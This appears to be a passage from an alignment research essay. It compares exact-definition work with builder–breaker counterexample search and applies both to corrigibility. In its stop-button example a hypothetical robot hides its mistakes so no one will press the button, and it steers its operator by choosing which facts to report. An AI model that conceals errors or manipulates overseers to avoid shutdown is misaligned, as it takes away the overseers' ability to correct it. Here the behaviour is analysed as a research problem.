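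Wentworth suggests defining a concept for one use at a time. In his comment on *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, he says he doesn't usually expect a good definition from fewer than three uses, and compares this to locating a point by taking bearings from several places. The uses should be as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same concept. A researcher who defines the concept for one use and only plans to do the others hasn't followed this advice.

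The complaint also comes from people who care about foundations. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025), the researcher tsvibt tells readers to question what truth, goodness and concepts are. In a comment, the same researcher imagines ancient Greeks trying to reach the Moon, and compares most work on agent foundations to "mathematicians screwing around". The mathematicians would eventually develop calculus, which the rocket builders would need, but it would take a very long time.

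This advice is for newcomers to do five or ten times as much builder–breaker as they otherwise would. They should break about five proposals, do something else for a while, then invent one or two of their own and break those too. They should mostly work on complete proposals, because a person who studies only components won't learn to spot what tsvibt calls shell games, such as a plan that makes one component look easy by leaving all the difficulty to another.

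The advice also includes an inverted version of the game. After a scheme fails, the researcher makes a sweeping claim, such as "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then argues against it. The claim is often wrong, but if it survives, the researcher has learned what purpose a definition of X would serve.

### What they still disagree about

Most of these people would use both methods but switch between them at different times. Christiano wants several concrete failures before he looks for the concept behind them. Soares thinks he can already see the central difficulty and doesn't want to wait for more examples. Demski's exercise suggests switching when a vague plan seems plausible but people can't judge it without defining its terms.

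In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth warns against moving from abstract ideas to concrete ones too early or too late. Some people never turn their abstract ideas into anything usable, while others adopt an ad hoc version too soon, and advice that helps one group will make the other group's mistake worse.

Soares and Christiano also count different things as progress. Soares would consider it an enormous advance if somebody could build a highly capable AI system that predictably turned as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Nobody wants that outcome, but it would show that people could aim such a system at a concept of their choosing. Christiano would count a scheme that overcame the failures he can describe, and he thinks these descriptions capture why existing approaches would fail. Someone who expects a sharp left turn could think the same scheme makes no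 progress on the problem that matters most.

Demski's idea of a robust plan offers a way to compare results from the two methods. A new theorem about natural latents contributes if some safety argument can use it as a step, and a new penalty for reporters contributes if it makes one of the argument's assumptions more plausible. People can still disagree about how much each result is worth, because they disagree about which plans might work. *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis* points out that research that looks too abstract to one person can look too concrete to another who expects different dangers. A commenter there suggests being as abstract as the failures of one's plans require, and treating any further abstraction as a risky investment.

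The sharpest conflict between the two methods is about how long the work takes. *A note about differential technological development* argues that many people can observe current AI systems at once, while conceptual work often has to happen in sequence. In the worst case, a theory can't be finished until a new generation of researchers has grown up with the half-finished version.

Soares estimates that this research would take a century. He says that only about three to six people were doing it and suggests that a group of fifty might include someone who finds a shortcut. With ten times as many researchers, the work would take ten years if they could divide it perfectly. If half of it had to happen in sequence, that half would still take fifty years and the rest would take five.

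A person who expects powerful AI soon could argue for starting the slow work on exact definitions immediately, or for giving up on it. The choice depends on whether a partial theory would be useful. A half-finished definition may still help a Breaker find failures, but it can't support a guarantee.

### Corrigibility under each method

Soares thinks corrigibility is plausibly much easier to achieve than giving an AI system a full set of human values. But he says that choosing a simpler goal doesn't solve the problem of getting the system to pursue it, or to keep pursuing it as it becomes more capable. Exact definitions would approach this problem by specifying what it means for a system to pursue the goal, and counterexample search would look for cases where a proposed solution fails.

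Suppose a Builder gives a robot a stop button and rewards it for stopping whenever someone presses it. The Breaker describes a robot that always stops when told to but hides its mistakes so that nobody will want to press the button. The Builder adds a rule that the robot must not influence whether anyone presses the button. The players now have to decide what counts as influence.

Someone looking for an exact definition might begin there and allow the robot to take an action a only if

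P(press | a) = P(press | the robot does nothing)

where P is the probability that the operator presses the button. Suppose the robot has damaged a machine without the operator noticing. If it does nothing, the chance of a press is 10 percent, and if it reports the damage, the chance is 90 percent. The definition forbids the honest report and allows the robot to stay silent.

A better definition might require the operator to press the button exactly when they would if they knew the relevant facts. The robot then has to report the damage. But it may know thousands of facts, and it could steer the operator towards either decision by choosing which ones to mention. Soares raises the same difficulty about truthful AI, where somebody has to decide what a system can honestly leave out.

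The researcher would follow Wentworth's advice and try the definition on very different cases. A lawyer may argue against a client's instructions and then follow them, so a definition that forbids all influence fails here too. A company may let auditors correct its accounts but overwhelm the auditors with irrelevant documents. If one formula gives the right answer for the robot, the lawyer and the company, it is more likely to work in the next case.

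The Builder still has to train the robot. A robot that always reports its mistakes would get the same reward as one that reports only those the operator could discover, which is the ELK problem again. Both researchers now need to know what the robot knows. The Builder would probably look for a training method that favours the honest robot, while the other researcher would probably study what it means for any system to know something.

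A quantilizer might let researchers avoid defining corrigibility for a limited task. Suppose a person in the robot's position would, one time in a million, choose a plan that disables the shutdown button. A robot that chose once at random from the top 1 percent of that person's plans would disable it at most one time in ten thousand.
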